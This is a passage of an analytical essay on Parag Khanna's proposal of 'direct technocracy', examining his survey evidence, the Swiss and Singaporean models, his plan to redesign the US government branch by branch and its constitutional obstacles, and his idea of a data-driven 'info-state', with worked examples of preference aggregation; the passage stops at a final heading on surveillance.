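# Parag Khanna's Technocracy in America and the case for direct technocracy

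## The book and its claim that governments should be judged by results

In his short 2017 book *Technocracy in America: Rise of the Info-State*, the geopolitical writer Parag Khanna proposes a new form of government for the United States. Under this system, which he calls "direct technocracy", experts lead and continuously consult the public through votes and data. Khanna comes from Kanpur, India, grew up in the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Germany, and holds a doctorate from the London School of Economics. He was a senior fellow at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore when the book appeared, and he now runs AlphaGeo, a company that scores places for resilience and sells the data to investors.

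CreateSpace, Amazon's self-publishing service, published the book on 10 January 2017, between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. Parag Khanna said in a 2017 interview on his website that he had meant the text to be the final section of his previous book, *Connectography* (2016), but cut it for length. He had written a couple of sentences on the assumption that Hillary Clinton would win, and he changed little else after the election.

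Technocracy is government in which people chosen for their expertise, rather than by election, hold much of the power to decide policy. Khanna uses "technocrat" more narrowly than most people. In the same interview he reserved the word for career professionals who know how to run large bureaucracies and who rose by merit. This excludes most graduates of good law schools and Barack Obama, who in Khanna's view had managed nothing before he became president. Meritocracy is the selection of officials by demonstrated ability, for example through examinations and their record in the service. In a direct democracy, citizens vote on laws and policies themselves, through referendums and initiatives.

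The most important term in the book's argument is output legitimacy, the right to govern that comes from delivering good results rather than from citizens' participation. R Street Institute's *Reviving Expertise in a Populist Age* discusses Khanna alongside the philosopher Jason Brennan, who would give more political power to the knowledgeable, in practice by testing voters. Khanna would instead change who administers the country and how, and Americans would still elect a president.

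The trade reviewer Kirkus Reviews called *Technocracy in America* "refreshingly original" and some of its judgments "peremptory and strident". Khanna takes it for granted that Brexit was a debacle, and he declares seven heads better than one without mentioning Alexander Hamilton's case for a single executive. Most of the other prominent comments are endorsements that Khanna prints on his own page for the book, so they were chosen to sell it. The economist Tyler Cowen praised it as an important rethinking of what has gone wrong in the United States, but said he did not agree with everything in it. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School called the argument essentially correct and asked readers to suspend the "sensible judgment" that the reforms are politically impossible.

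### The argument from results

Yevhen Laniuk, a Ukrainian philosopher and critic of the book, quotes its main claims with page numbers in *Utopia Revived?* (2020). The following summary of the argument draws on those quotations and on Khanna's 2017 interviews.

1. People care more about safety, housing, work and old age than about how democratic their state is (page 14).
2. Democracy is therefore a means, and good governance is the end. Khanna calls democracy "a principle to be observed" on the way to that higher objective (page 21), and holds that democratic input "can never compensate" for a failure to deliver the basics (page 20).
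3. The United States delivers less than its best-governed peers. In the interview on Parag Khanna's website he said that in many countries the median person does better than the average American.
4. A country can borrow institutions that work elsewhere. In The Cipher Brief's *Fix What is Broken*, another interview, Khanna described the world's systems of government as a menu from which Americans can pick single dishes without buying the whole Chinese or Swiss model.
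5. So the United States should borrow them.

Khanna's models are Switzerland and Singapore. The first two premises are the moral part of his argument, and they don't answer the design question of whether those countries' institutions would still work once separated from each other and moved to a country of continental size. If those premises fail, a better-run country might still have less right to govern than a worse-run one.

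### What the 49 per cent were asked

Khanna used a survey result as evidence that the public is on his side. In a *Straits Times* article of 21 January 2017, which the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2017) republished, he wrote that 49 per cent of Americans "now believe that experts should decide what is best", but he named no source. The number and wording match a finding from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes, that Foa and Mounk (2016) had reported six months earlier in *The Democratic Disconnect*.

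Interviewers for that survey described four political systems and asked whether each would be a very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad way of governing the country. One was "having experts, not government, make decisions according to what they think is best". The share of Americans who called this very or fairly good rose from 36 per cent in 1995 to 49 per cent in 2011.

The figure was thus more than five years old when Khanna wrote "now". More importantly, respondents rated each system separately and never had to choose between experts and elections. The American Interest's *A Republic, If You Can Keep It* (2016) analyses the same answers. Approval of democracy fell from 93 per cent in 1995 to about 84 per cent in 2011. Since 49 per cent approved of expert rule, at least about a third of Americans approved of both (84 + 49 − 100 = 33). Over the same years, approval of a strong leader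 who need not bother with parliament and elections rose from 24 to 31 per cent, and approval of army rule from 7 to 16. Approval of all three alternatives rose, which looks more like general discontent than a preference for career civil servants.

Later surveys are similarly ambiguous. In 2023 the Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* reported that a median of 58 per cent across 24 countries thought expert rule a good way to govern, compared with 70 per cent for direct democracy and 77 per cent for representative democracy. One finding favours Khanna, because people do seem to judge experts by their results. Among Americans who thought that public health officials had handled COVID-19 well, 59 per cent approved of expert rule, against 35 per cent of those who thought they had handled it badly.

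Most Americans side with the public when a poll question contrasts it with experts. In a YouGov poll of December 2025, 61 per cent agreed that the people, "not experts or elites", should make most political decisions. But 56 per cent also agreed that ordinary people lack the information to decide well on many policies, and 58 per cent agreed that complex problems need professional government institutions. Many Americans apparently want professionals to do the work of government and the public to make the decisions.

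No respondents in these surveys weighed democracy against safe streets or affordable housing, so the surveys don't test the premise that people care more about safety and housing. The premise is probably true of what occupies people from day to day, but it is a poor guide to what they would give up. Someone who thinks about rent every week and elections once every four years may still refuse to give up elections, and people who hold a right securely have little reason to worry about it. So even if people think less about democracy, it takes a separate argument to show that democracy is only a means.

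Khanna did not always take that step. In *No longer in thrall to Western democracy, Asia turns to technocrats*, Khanna (2017) wrote that good governments get their legitimacy both from the process that selects them and from what they deliver. This position is more moderate and more defensible than the one on page 20 of the book. His list of what citizens everywhere want includes infrastructure, clean water, schools and childcare, but also freedom of expression, so he counts a political liberty among the results.

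### Liberty and procedure

Laniuk objects that liberty does not belong on such a list. The objection draws on a distinction by the mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre between two ethical systems. The first forbids evil, so a government may not violate rights to reach its goals. The second promotes good and permits harm when the greater good requires it. Laniuk places Khanna's argument in the second because it treats democratic liberty as something to trade for performance. Laniuk gives the example of the Soviet Union, which had many of the things that Khanna says people measure their lives by, including safe cities, affordable homes and a plan for old age, but lacked liberty.

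The example seriously weakens the book's version of the argument. If delivering the basics were enough to make a government legitimate, a police state that housed everyone would be legitimate. Khanna could add freedom to the basics, as his list in the article does, but that would only partly answer the objection, because enough of another result could still outweigh freedom. Laniuk wants liberty to limit what a government may do in pursuit of any result, however much good housing it provides.

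Laniuk overreaches elsewhere, arguing that liberty should never be limited for the sake of effective governance, a standard that would be hard to reconcile with ordinary taxation. Laniuk also accuses Khanna of rejecting the people's sovereignty altogether, though Khanna's plan keeps elections and adds referendums. The essay's practical questions about what happens when technocrats abuse their power, and how a society takes that power back, are harder to dismiss.

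The Cipher Brief put a similar question to Khanna, who replied that people were then worried about democracy itself producing tyranny, so democracy could hardly be a guarantee against it. He cited Plato's view that democracy decays into tyranny unless guardians moderate it, and added that the guardians might be elected and need not serve for life. His reply shows that elections are not sufficient protection against tyranny, but it does not show that guardians are any safer. He also relies largely on elections to protect against bad guardians.

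Adrienne Fichter objects on other grounds in Swissinfo's *A critic who misunderstands Swiss democracy*. Fichter sees democracy as an open procedure whose decisions are legitimate because the citizens they affect took part in making them. The Swiss hoped for more prosperity when they introduced the popular initiative, which lets citizens put a proposal to a national vote, but Fichter treats that hope as secondary to the wishes and concerns that citizens bring into the process. On this view, a government that correctly guessed every voter's wishes and acted on them would still lack the participation that makes decisions legitimate.

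Fichter's point is strongest where people disagree about what a good result is. A vote on immigration gives the losing side a reason to accept the outcome, because its votes counted equally. A promise to "deliver" gives it no such reason, because the two sides want opposite things. The point is weaker where nearly everyone agrees on the result they want. Few people would think a government legitimate merely because it followed the correct procedure while letting the water supply fail. Both process and results seem to matter, as Khanna's own article allowed, and the disagreement is over which should give way when they conflict. Khanna's answer, on page 20 of the book, is that China's rise has shown that delivery without democracy is better than a system "too democratic at the expense of delivery".

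A year after publication he sounded less willing to choose. "I am not for the abolition of democracy," he told the journalist Bruno Kaufmann in Swissinfo's *Parag Khanna gives his prescription for democracy*, and he said he wanted democracies to become stronger. He asked for Swiss-style rights that give citizens a say between elections. He also conceded that his titles could mislead and said that publishers chose them, though the book's English edition came out through a self-publishing service. He blamed Singapore's poor marks in international rankings of democracy and freedom on "antiquated methods" and too much emphasis on traditional electoral democracy.

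The call for more direct rights answers part of Fichter's objection, since a binding referendum is full participation. Singapore offers much less participation. Kaufmann notes that it is only consultative there and depends on the leadership's goodwill. The complaint about rankings could be fair as a criticism of method, but a flawed measurement would not show that Singaporeans are free. In 2025, the page *How do you rank countries?* on Khanna's website listed a German-language article about him under a headline that translates as "Politics must solve people's problems; whether democratically or not is secondary".

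### Who chooses the measure

That article concerned a ranking of Khanna's own. If results decide who governs well, somebody has to say which results count, and in 2025 he published his answer, the Periodic Table of States. The announcement of Foreign Policy's *The Periodic Table of States* describes an index of more than two dozen measures in two groups, strength and "stateness". A state's stability score is the sum of the two:

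stability = strength + stateness

Khanna said the index had 26 variables in May 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Stability of Nations and the Next World Order*. Strength includes population, territory, natural resources, industrial capacity and military power. Stateness covers the quality of institutions, public services, infrastructure, the rule of law, median income, inequality, and the security of food and energy. In the finews.asia interview *Parag Khanna*, he said the variables are weighted equally.

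Switzerland ranks first in the index. Bardsley (2025), in *How do you rank countries?*, lists the next four as Germany, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, with Canada, the United States, France, Denmark and the United Kingdom completing the top ten. China is 13th, Saudi Arabia 24th and Iceland 50th, out of 196. Khanna told finews.asia that Singapore is in the top ten, but Bardsley's top ten does not include it. On either account, electoral democracies hold at least nine of the ten places, which counts against using the index to show that democracy matters little to performance. The index does not prove that democracy matters a lot either, because it partly measures democracy itself. One of its sources, the Worldwide Governance Indicators, includes a score for "voice and accountability".

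Much of the ranking depends on the choice of variables and weights. Take two invented states. State A scores 80 for strength and 60 for stateness, and State B scores 30 and 90. Simple addition puts A ahead by 140 to 120. If stateness counts double, B is ahead by 210 to 200, and B ranks higher whenever stateness counts more than five-thirds as much as strength. Equal weights do not avoid the problem, because a subject then counts for more if more variables measure it. Adding a second measure of military power would double that subject's weight.

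Khanna acknowledged at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States owes its sixth place to its strength score, and that it does "really quite poorly" against its peers on inequality and public services. This partly supports his premise that America delivers less than the best-governed states, but it also means that his headline ranking hides the failing his book is about. He said that small countries are "heavily penalized" for a size they cannot change. People's plans for old age don't depend on the area of their country, so half of the index measures something other than the results that the book says people care about. The stateness score alone would come closer to measuring those results.

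He defended the index there as based on data rather than opinion, unlike ratings that a group of academics settles among themselves. The data may well be objective, but choosing what to include is a judgment, and he made it openly when he told Bardsley that the index puts "decidedly less" emphasis on democracy than others do. Laniuk's worry applies here, because with 26 equal weights, a variable for press freedom would make up less than four per cent of the total, and a government that closed every newspaper could earn the points back with better roads and a stronger currency.

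Frederic Schneider, an economist whom Bardsley interviewed, doubts that any single figure can show how well a government performs, however many measures go into it. Countries have different goals, and so do the ministers of education and defence within one country. Schneider would keep the indicators separate and let policymakers pick those that suit their purpose. That would make the choice of indicators visible, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give railways relative to a free press. Khanna and his team made that decision for the Periodic Table of States. If a government judged itself by such a table, the officials who compiled it would decide, unless voters could overrule them.

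## Direct technocracy and the redesign of American government

Khanna gave his fullest definition of direct technocracy to The Cipher Brief. The system combines Swiss-style votes on individual policies with expert committees. The committees study election results, surveys and large data sets, then choose the policies they judge best for society in the long run.

Voting and consultation distinguish direct technocracy from rule by experts alone. In a January 2017 article republished by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, Khanna called his system a "middle path" and warned that authoritarian technocrats can be "tone-deaf" and provoke resentment.

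Jason Brennan's epistocracy also differs from Khanna's direct technocracy, because it changes the electorate to favour knowledgeable voters. In *Epistocracy at Aeon*, Brennan (2016) called it a mistake to picture this as the rule of "an elite band of technocrats", since power would still be spread among the many. If an economics professor and a voter who cannot name the treasury secretary both took part in a referendum, Khanna would count their votes equally. The professor would gain extra power only by joining the government, whereas Brennan would give the professor more say as a voter.

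Khanna's definition does not specify who decides when voters and experts disagree. In Switzerland the voters do, because referendums are binding, whereas in Singapore the government consults people and then decides. Khanna's wording suggests that he leans towards Singapore's approach. In *Recovering the Promise of Technocracy*, Khanna (2017) equated the virtues of democracy with "voter input", and in the Lee Kuan Yew School article the expert committees balance short-term needs against long-term goals.

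### The Swiss and Singaporean models

In that article Khanna wrote that Switzerland has practised direct democracy since 1291, the traditional date of the confederation's founding. At the national level, Swiss citizens have voted on constitutional amendments only since 1848. They won the right to challenge laws in 1874 and to propose amendments in 1891.

Switzerland requires 100,000 signatures to propose a constitutional amendment and 50,000, collected within 100 days, to challenge a law. It has no national initiative for ordinary laws. A 2018 review on the blog Esoteric Revue quotes the book as saying, incorrectly, that 100,000 signatures are enough to propose or challenge laws and constitutional amendments.

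The lower number helps explain the Swiss institution that Khanna most wants to copy, the Federal Council. Parliament elects the seven members of this national executive to four-year terms, and the main parties share the seats. They have a strong reason to share, because a large party left out could collect signatures against one law after another. Khanna values the council for its continuity and for including rivals, but a country that copied it without the referendum would lose much of the pressure that holds it together.

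Khanna is less reliable on the Swiss parliament. He claimed in the book that the Swiss find it so irritating that someone had recently launched an initiative to abolish it, but the Federal Chancellery told Swissinfo that no such initiative existed. Khanna may have been thinking of a plan to fill the lower house by lot, which would have kept the parliament.

Khanna models his civil service on Singapore's. Officials there earn high salaries and move between portfolios as they rise, and each minister works with a permanent secretary who knows the field. Planners in every ministry, whom Khanna calls "foresight officers", write scenarios of how events might develop, and the government tracks its progress against numerical targets. Ministers also rotate between portfolios, and Khanna noted that a foreign minister appointed in 2015 still served in the cabinet with his predecessor.

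In a January 2017 Quartz essay, *Seven presidents are better than one*, Khanna wrote that Switzerland, Singapore and China are each led by "a committee of seven", but his own description of Singapore lists fifteen ministers: a prime minister, two deputies and a dozen others. He also describes a party committee of 12 to 18 members that helps steer the agenda. Singapore has an ordinary cabinet under a prime minister, and one party has governed since 1959. It is a good example of experienced ministers, but it does not support the case for a small executive shared among rivals.

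By 2025 Khanna mostly credited the civil service for the success of both Switzerland and Singapore. He told finews.asia that things work in Switzerland "not because of democracy" but because of competent professional officials. When the interviewer asked whether Singapore's political autocracy troubled him, he called it "a great virtue". He offered no comparison to separate the effect of Swiss officials from that of Swiss voters, who can overturn the officials' proposals.

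### China's collective leadership

Later events have undermined Khanna's praise of China. In the Quartz essay he described the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's seven top leaders, as a team with a full decade to carry out its policies before "passing the baton". He expected Xi Jinping's successor to spend at least five years in the leadership before taking over, and wrote that Xi was not a "bad emperor".

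The party congress of October 2017 put no evident successor on the committee. In March 2018 the National People's Congress removed the limit of two consecutive terms for the president. Xi took a third term as party leader in October 2022 and a third as president in March 2023. The post of party leader, which carries the real power, never had a formal term limit. The ten-year handover was a custom, and only one leader, Hu Jintao, had served exactly ten years.

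The committee didn't stop Xi from ending the custom. A seven-member committee can restrain its leader only if the leader does not control who the other six members are. The Swiss council meets this condition because parliament elects each councillor separately. Khanna's American committee would partly meet it, since many of its members would have their own voters.

He also overstated the experience of Chinese leaders. In HuffPost's *Sick Of American Democracy?* he wrote that they had governed provinces "as large as America". Guangdong, the most populous province, had about 126 million people at the 2020 census, well under half the American population. But running Guangdong is better preparation for national office than most American presidents have had, so his point about experience still holds.

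### The American plan, branch by branch

Khanna would abolish the Electoral College and make the winner of the national popular vote president. In HuffPost he wrote that in America direct democracy applies "first and foremost" to choosing the president. That is an odd use of the term, since voters would be choosing a person rather than a policy. The Esoteric Revue reviewer describes a federal government checked by public referendums, but Khanna's summaries of the plan for The Cipher Brief and Geopolitical Monitor include no procedure for them.

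The president would share power with a committee, and Khanna's accounts of it differ:

- The book's description on BookLife, a site for self-published authors, has a "seven-member presidency".
- In the Quartz essay an executive committee sits inside a larger cabinet. It consists of the president, the vice president and the holders of five to seven key portfolios, such as defence and the treasury.
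- Khanna told The Cipher Brief that "a half dozen, or a dozen" people would flank the president.
- In HuffPost a council of half a dozen replaces the cabinet, and the country also has a prime minister. Khanna imagined "President Hillary Clinton" working with "Prime Minister Paul Ryan".
- According to the Esoteric Revue review, members of parliament supply all seven members of the executive.

Where the committee gets its authority matters more than the numbers. A president has a strong claim to overrule six colleagues if the whole country elects him, but not if parliament picks him as one of seven. In the Quartz essay, Khanna says that Trump would have to "win over" the committee's members, but not whether they could outvote the president. Khanna was still making the case in 2020, when Landy interviewed him for the magazine Fast Company in *To save America, break up the presidency*.

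The Quartz essay describes the cabinet in the most detail. About half its members would also be sitting members of Congress or governors. A quarter would be experienced civil servants, and the president would personally invite the rest. Khanna would also merge Transportation with Housing and Urban Development, Defense with Homeland Security, Education with Labor, and Energy with Agriculture, Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency.

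Khanna would turn Congress into a multi-party parliament, arguing that coalitions have to keep their promises or risk a snap election. Switzerland does not work this way, because its parliament cannot dismiss the Federal Council mid-term and the council cannot dissolve parliament. Khanna therefore combines two systems that hold governments accountable in different ways, and he does not explain how a council designed for continuity would survive frequent dissolutions of parliament.

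An Assembly of Governors would replace the Senate. Each state would elect two governors, one to work in the state capital and one in Washington. Khanna told Geopolitical Monitor that governors run large bureaucracies and manage budgets while senators "talk and debate". He also expects governors to cooperate, because their states depend on one another. The plan keeps equal representation for each state, the Senate's most criticised feature, so California, with about 39 million people, would have the same representation as Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000. This fits poorly with his complaint that the Electoral College is undemocratic.

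Khanna proposes that Supreme Court justices serve ten years and that a committee of judicial experts nominate them. The court would also propose constitutional amendments instead of waiting for cases. Term limits have wide support among scholars. When the National Constitution Center, a museum and debating forum in Philadelphia, asked three teams of scholars to draft amendments, all three were open to term limits, and they later jointly settled on 18 years. The longer term has the advantage of giving each president fewer appointments. With nine justices serving ten years each, a two-term president would fill about seven seats, compared with four if the justices served 18 years. Khanna's nominating committee would reduce the president's influence, but the court's makeup would then depend heavily on who chose the committee.

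The last part of Khanna's redesign is a rebuilt civil service with better pay, longer careers and fewer political appointees in charge. In The Cipher Brief, he called the existing service's weakness "a money and a manpower issue" and blamed cuts since the Reagan years.

### What the plan would need in law

The president could make some of these changes alone, but others need a constitutional amendment, which two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states must approve.

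| Proposal | Simplest legal route |
|---|---|
| Executive committee that advises | Presidential decision |
| Executive committee that can overrule the president | Amendment |
| Civil servants and invited outsiders in the cabinet | Presidential decision, with Senate confirmation for department heads |
| Sitting members of Congress in the cabinet | Presidential decision if they only advise; otherwise amendment |
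| Merged departments | Statute |
| Better-paid, stronger civil service | Statute and funding |
| Proportional elections to the House | Statute |
| Prime minister and snap elections | Amendment |
| Popular election of the president | Amendment, or a compact among states holding 270 electoral votes |
| Ten-year court terms | Amendment, on the usual reading of tenure "during good Behaviour" |
| Supreme Court power to propose amendments | Amendment |
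| Assembly of Governors | Amendment, and perhaps every state's consent |

Khanna underestimates the difficulty of putting legislators in the cabinet. He argues in the Quartz essay that the Constitution does not mention the cabinet, so a president can build it at will, and that members of Congress may join much as they accept a committee appointment. But the Incompatibility Clause, in Article I, bars anyone "holding any Office under the United States" from sitting in either house. Members of Congress may advise a president, but if they only advise, the president still decides alone and there is no collective presidency. If they make binding decisions or run departments, they almost certainly hold an office and must leave Congress. The clause does not cover governors, whose offices belong to the states, although many state constitutions bar them from also holding a federal post.

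The Senate is even harder to replace. Article V forbids any amendment that deprives a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Heaney points out in *Two Amendments on the Senate* that even an amendment cannot avoid this rule without unanimous agreement. Khanna could reply that his assembly treats every state equally, so no state loses anything relative to the others. A small state could answer that it had a right to a vote in the Senate, which no longer exists. No court has ruled on the point, and one state's refusal would be enough to start the dispute.

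It would be safer to keep the Senate and put governors in its seats. Starrett, in *What if governors were also senators*, thinks such a plan could preserve the separation of powers. But governors would often be away, which would strengthen acting governors at home and Senate staff in Washington, and voters would struggle to separate a governor's state record from the federal one. Starrett also suspects that governors might spend more federal money to prop up state budgets, whereas Khanna expects them to put national priorities first. Khanna's second governor would solve the problem of absence, but that governor would not be running a state, and experience of running a state was the reason for preferring governors to senators.

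The multi-party Congress is more practical than the table might suggest, because Khanna could get much of the party competition he wants without a prime minister or a constitutional amendment. Congress could adopt proportional representation for the House, giving parties seats in proportion to their votes, by repealing a 1967 law that requires single-member districts. New America's *The Case for Multiparty Presidentialism* recommends this change while keeping the president, because proportional representation would let moderates win seats even where they are a minority in every district.

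Khanna also suggested a smaller change in Geopolitical Monitor: the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' questions, should prepare bills and narrow the options to those that benefit the most citizens. Congress could make this change itself. The service would then have to decide whose benefits count, a political judgment it now leaves to legislators.

### Objections to the plan

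Alexander Hamilton defended a single executive in Federalist 70 (1788). He argued that one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch", while several people quarrel and then blame one another, so the public cannot tell whom to punish. Khanna argues that the job is too complex for one person to keep every matter in view, and that a president surrounded by experienced colleagues will make fewer rash decisions. Orentlicher argues against Hamilton more fully in *Political Dysfunction and the Election of Donald Trump*. He holds that a single presidency feeds polarisation and makes misguided decisions more likely, and he proposes two presidents from different parties.

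Khanna and Orentlicher are persuasive about the quality of decisions, but Hamilton's point about blame is harder to answer. Swiss voters can accept shared responsibility because they can reject a law without working out which councillor to punish. Americans under Khanna's plan would need a comparable federal referendum, which is the part of the plan he describes least.

Others object that the United States, with about 340 million people, is much larger than Singapore, with about six million, or Switzerland, with about nine million. Khanna replies that countries can choose individual reforms. This is true of civil service pay or scenario planning, but less so of institutions that depend on each other, such as the Swiss council and referendum. In HuffPost he accepted that size makes the task harder and concluded that each of some 350 metropolitan areas needs its own economic plan. At the Council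 on Foreign Relations in 2025 he said that small states, unlike the United States, can adopt an idea in the morning and have it in place by dinner. Later in the same talk he said that carrying out long-term plans is "not a big state/small state thing" but a matter of will and competence.

The most serious objection is Laniuk's question of how the public would take power back from experts who abuse it. Under the Quartz plan, voters could remove the elected half of the cabinet and the president could dismiss the invited quarter. Taking power back from the civil servants would be harder, because Khanna wants to protect them from political appointees and have them carry out long-term plans across administrations, even when elected politicians do nothing. That independence could help them resist a good president as well as a bad one.

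Khanna's appeal to Plato's guardians does not help here, because voters would not elect the career officials. His better answer, in the book, is that the distribution of authority is "as powerful a check on tyranny as democracy". Strong states and cities can obstruct a federal government that oversteps, but they cannot dismiss a federal official. The political theorist Samuel Bagg argues that elections are valuable even when voters know little, because reserving some powers for ordinary citizens makes it harder for an elite to capture the state. Direct technocracy would keep that protection only if citizens' votes could bind the experts.

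### The civil service since 2025

The federal civil service has moved away from Khanna's model. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, said that about 317,000 employees left in 2025 and about 68,000 were hired. The net loss was about a tenth of a workforce of roughly 2.4 million. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order reviving a category of policy-related posts, now called Schedule Policy/Career, whose holders lose most of their protection against dismissal. The agency, which issued the final rule in February 2026, estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 posts.

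Supporters of the order say that officials who shape policy should answer to the elected president. This clearly answers who removes experts, a question Khanna's plan leaves open. But the order also makes it easier for a president to replace experienced officials with loyal ones, the practice Khanna wrote his book to end.

Khanna has changed his emphasis. In a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he was writing an essay on America as a "technocratic republican empire". He treated empire as a fact about the country and asked what kind of empire it should be. He said Americans would not want to shed more of their democratic characteristics, but his new phrase has no equivalent of the "direct" in "direct technocracy".

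His practical suggestion was also narrower than the 2017 blueprint. He proposed independent public bodies, modelled on central banks, to manage infrastructure, health care or a national investment fund under political oversight. He said Congress would not have to create them because a president could simply announce a ten-year vision. But Congress created the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, by law in 1913. A body that existed only by presidential order would depend on the next president's approval. A ten-year plan would normally outlast the president who announced it, because the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

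## The info-state and government by data

Khanna wants experts to consult the public constantly, which no country could do by ballot alone, so he expects data to fill the gaps between votes. He set out this idea, which he calls the info-state, in a one-page essay four years before the book. *Rise of the Info-States* (Global Brief, 2013) defines an info-state as a city, city-state or small nation that "governs as much through data as via democracy".

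Khanna built the info-state from older descriptions of the state. In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell described the garrison state, in which a military and political elite runs society. Territory matters little to Richard Rosecrance's virtual state (1996), which sends production abroad and invests in skills and capital. The market state, from Philip Bobbitt's *The Shield of Achilles* (2002), measures success by the commercial opportunities open to individuals. Khanna also credits the Japanese strategist Kenichi Ohmae, who expected clusters of cities to become the centres of world power. An info-state needs both the security of a garrison state and the foreign connections of a virtual state, and Khanna admits that this reliance on "secure connectedness" may be its most prominent weakness.

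Khanna wrote in a January 2017 *Straits Times* article, republished by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, that scholars of the 1940s had "praised" garrison states. Lasswell described the garrison state as a danger that friends of democracy should try to delay. He worried that soldiers, the specialists in violence, would displace businessmen as the dominant group, and a reader might worry similarly about specialists in data.

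Khanna thought the timing of decisions was what made the info-state new. Technology lets a government make policy in "real-time", through constant consultation, instead of waiting for elections and the debates around them. He called this "post-modern democracy", or even "post-democracy", and hoped it would make progress easier to measure and leaders easier to hold to account.

Khanna's examples of info-states in 2013 were New York, Switzerland, Israel, Estonia, Dubai and Singapore. He noted that Dubai is a strict monarchy, but included it because its government uses social media and online services to canvass public opinion. So a place could be an info-state without letting anyone vote for its rulers. He thought Singapore was probably the most evolved. It had put government services online, tracked them against performance indicators and used a network of sensors to set road charges and monitor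 the environment.

By January 2017 Khanna had given democracy a larger place in the idea. He named Switzerland and Singapore as the best info-states and called both "verifiably democratic". In an article for the Indian magazine Open, Khanna (2017) defined technocracy as a system that "combines democracy and data". But his definition lists elections with surveys and social media analysis as forms of consultation, so votes are one source of information for the experts who make decisions.

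### From sensors to policy

Khanna's articles, and the passages that Laniuk quotes from the book, describe a process with four steps:

1. The government collects data. Sensors record traffic and pollution, public services keep records of their performance, and citizens vote, answer surveys and post on social media.
2. Analysts infer from the data what people need and want.
3. Expert committees weigh those needs and wishes against long-term goals and scenarios.
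4. The government adjusts its policy, measures the effect and begins again.

Singapore's road pricing shows why this loop appeals to Khanna. Sensors measure the traffic, the charge rises where the roads are crowded, and the next measurement shows whether the increase helped. Officials can change the charge without a vote each time, and they soon find out if they guessed wrong. But the loop works because the government has already decided that it wants faster traffic and that drivers should pay for it. Traffic counts cannot show whether the charge is fair to a cleaner who has to drive to work at eight.

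On page 81 of *Technocracy in America*, Khanna calls data-driven direct technocracy superior to representative democracy because it captures people's desires as they change and bypasses both the special interests of elected representatives and "corrupt middlemen". On the next page he writes that data "helps to balance what people want with what is good for them".

That sentence treats finding out people's preferences and overruling them as the same thing. Khanna has a good case on the first, which is a question of fact. Voters choose between candidates who each have views on dozens of subjects, so the winner learns little from the result about what voters think of any one subject. Researchers running a good survey can ask about a single subject and reach people who never vote. Overruling people for their own good is a question of authority. Even if officials have data showing that a road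 charge would reduce asthma, they cannot use it to establish their right to impose the charge on a public that has refused it.

Khanna's wish to overrule people also weakens his complaint about representatives. If politicians are a problem because they distort what people want, then experts who adjust those wishes for the people's own good are a problem for the same reason.

### A road charge and three measures of opinion

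An invented example shows how much Khanna leaves open. A city of 100,000 adults is considering a $5 charge for driving into the centre at rush hour. Of these adults, 30,000 drive in regularly, and 20 per cent of them support the charge. Among the other 70,000, support is 70 per cent. The city consults its citizens in every way Khanna recommends:

- **Survey:** A representative survey finds 55 per cent in favour, because 6,000 drivers and 49,000 other adults support the charge.
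- **Referendum:** The drivers have more at stake, so 80 per cent of them vote, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. The charge loses by 27,600 votes to 24,400, with 47 per cent in favour.
- **Social media:** Analysts collect 5,000 posts about the charge, and only 1,000 of them, or 20 per cent, are favourable. A few hundred angry drivers wrote most of the others.

All three figures are accurate, but they describe different groups of people. The city needs a preference aggregation rule, which turns many people's wishes into one decision. The table applies six such rules to the same invented city. Where officials compare gains and losses, each supporter gains $150 a year from the charge and each opponent loses $200.

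| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The referendum is binding | 47% in favour | No charge |
| The survey decides | 55% in favour | Charge |
| Survey and referendum count equally | 51% in favour | Charge |
| Survey, referendum and posts count equally | 41% in favour | No charge |
| Officials compare residents' gains and losses | $8.25m gained, $9m lost | No charge |
| Officials add $2m for health benefits that residents overlooked | $10.25m gained, $9m lost | Charge |

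Small changes in the rule can reverse the decision. If officials give the posts 4 per cent of the weight and divide the rest equally between the survey and the referendum, support falls below half, and a few hundred drivers defeat the charge. Khanna told readers of Open that technocratic leaders are "utilitarian in mindset", which suggests that his experts would compare gains and losses. They could then overrule the referendum based on their own health estimate.

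Better data would not remove the need for a rule. Suppose the city knows everyone's wishes exactly and is choosing between no charge, a $2 charge and a $5 charge. A third of residents prefer no charge, then $2, then $5. Another third prefer $2, then $5, then no charge. The remaining third want $5 but would rather have no charge than $2, which they consider a nuisance too small to clear the roads. Two-thirds of residents prefer no charge to $2, two-thirds prefer $2 to $5, and two-thirds prefer $5 to no charge, so whichever option the city picks, a majority would rather have another one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

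Adrienne Fichter raised the same objection in Swissinfo with a more contentious subject, immigration. She asked whether Khanna's politically neutral experts would have to treat a Facebook discussion that was hostile overall as a decision by the people and carry it out. She found no answer in the book, and pointed out that Swiss votes end in a binding yes or no.

Khanna could reply that no competent expert would treat Facebook users as representative of the electorate, and that his committees exist to make such judgments. This is sensible, but it lets the experts decide which evidence of the public's wishes counts, and they could discount whatever they disliked. The referendum in the example favours the group that turned out, so it is not obviously fairer than the survey. Its advantage is that everyone knows the rule beforehand and officials cannot change it after seeing the numbers.

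Khanna's remarks on algorithms do not supply a rule either. Fichter reports that Khanna says he does not want to build an algorithmic order, but to work with generative algorithms like those used in music and architecture, which are interactive and offer unlimited possibilities. They should also be unbiased, discriminate against nobody and adapt automatically. Fichter calls such algorithms utopian, at least for now.

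A program could correct for the angry drivers by giving less weight to people who post often. But someone would first have to decide whether it should represent voters, all adults, or also the commuters who live outside the city and would pay the charge. The program could be unbiased only relative to that choice. People would also adapt to a program that adjusted the charge automatically. Once drivers knew that their posts affected the charge, they would post more.

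### The charge of surveillance

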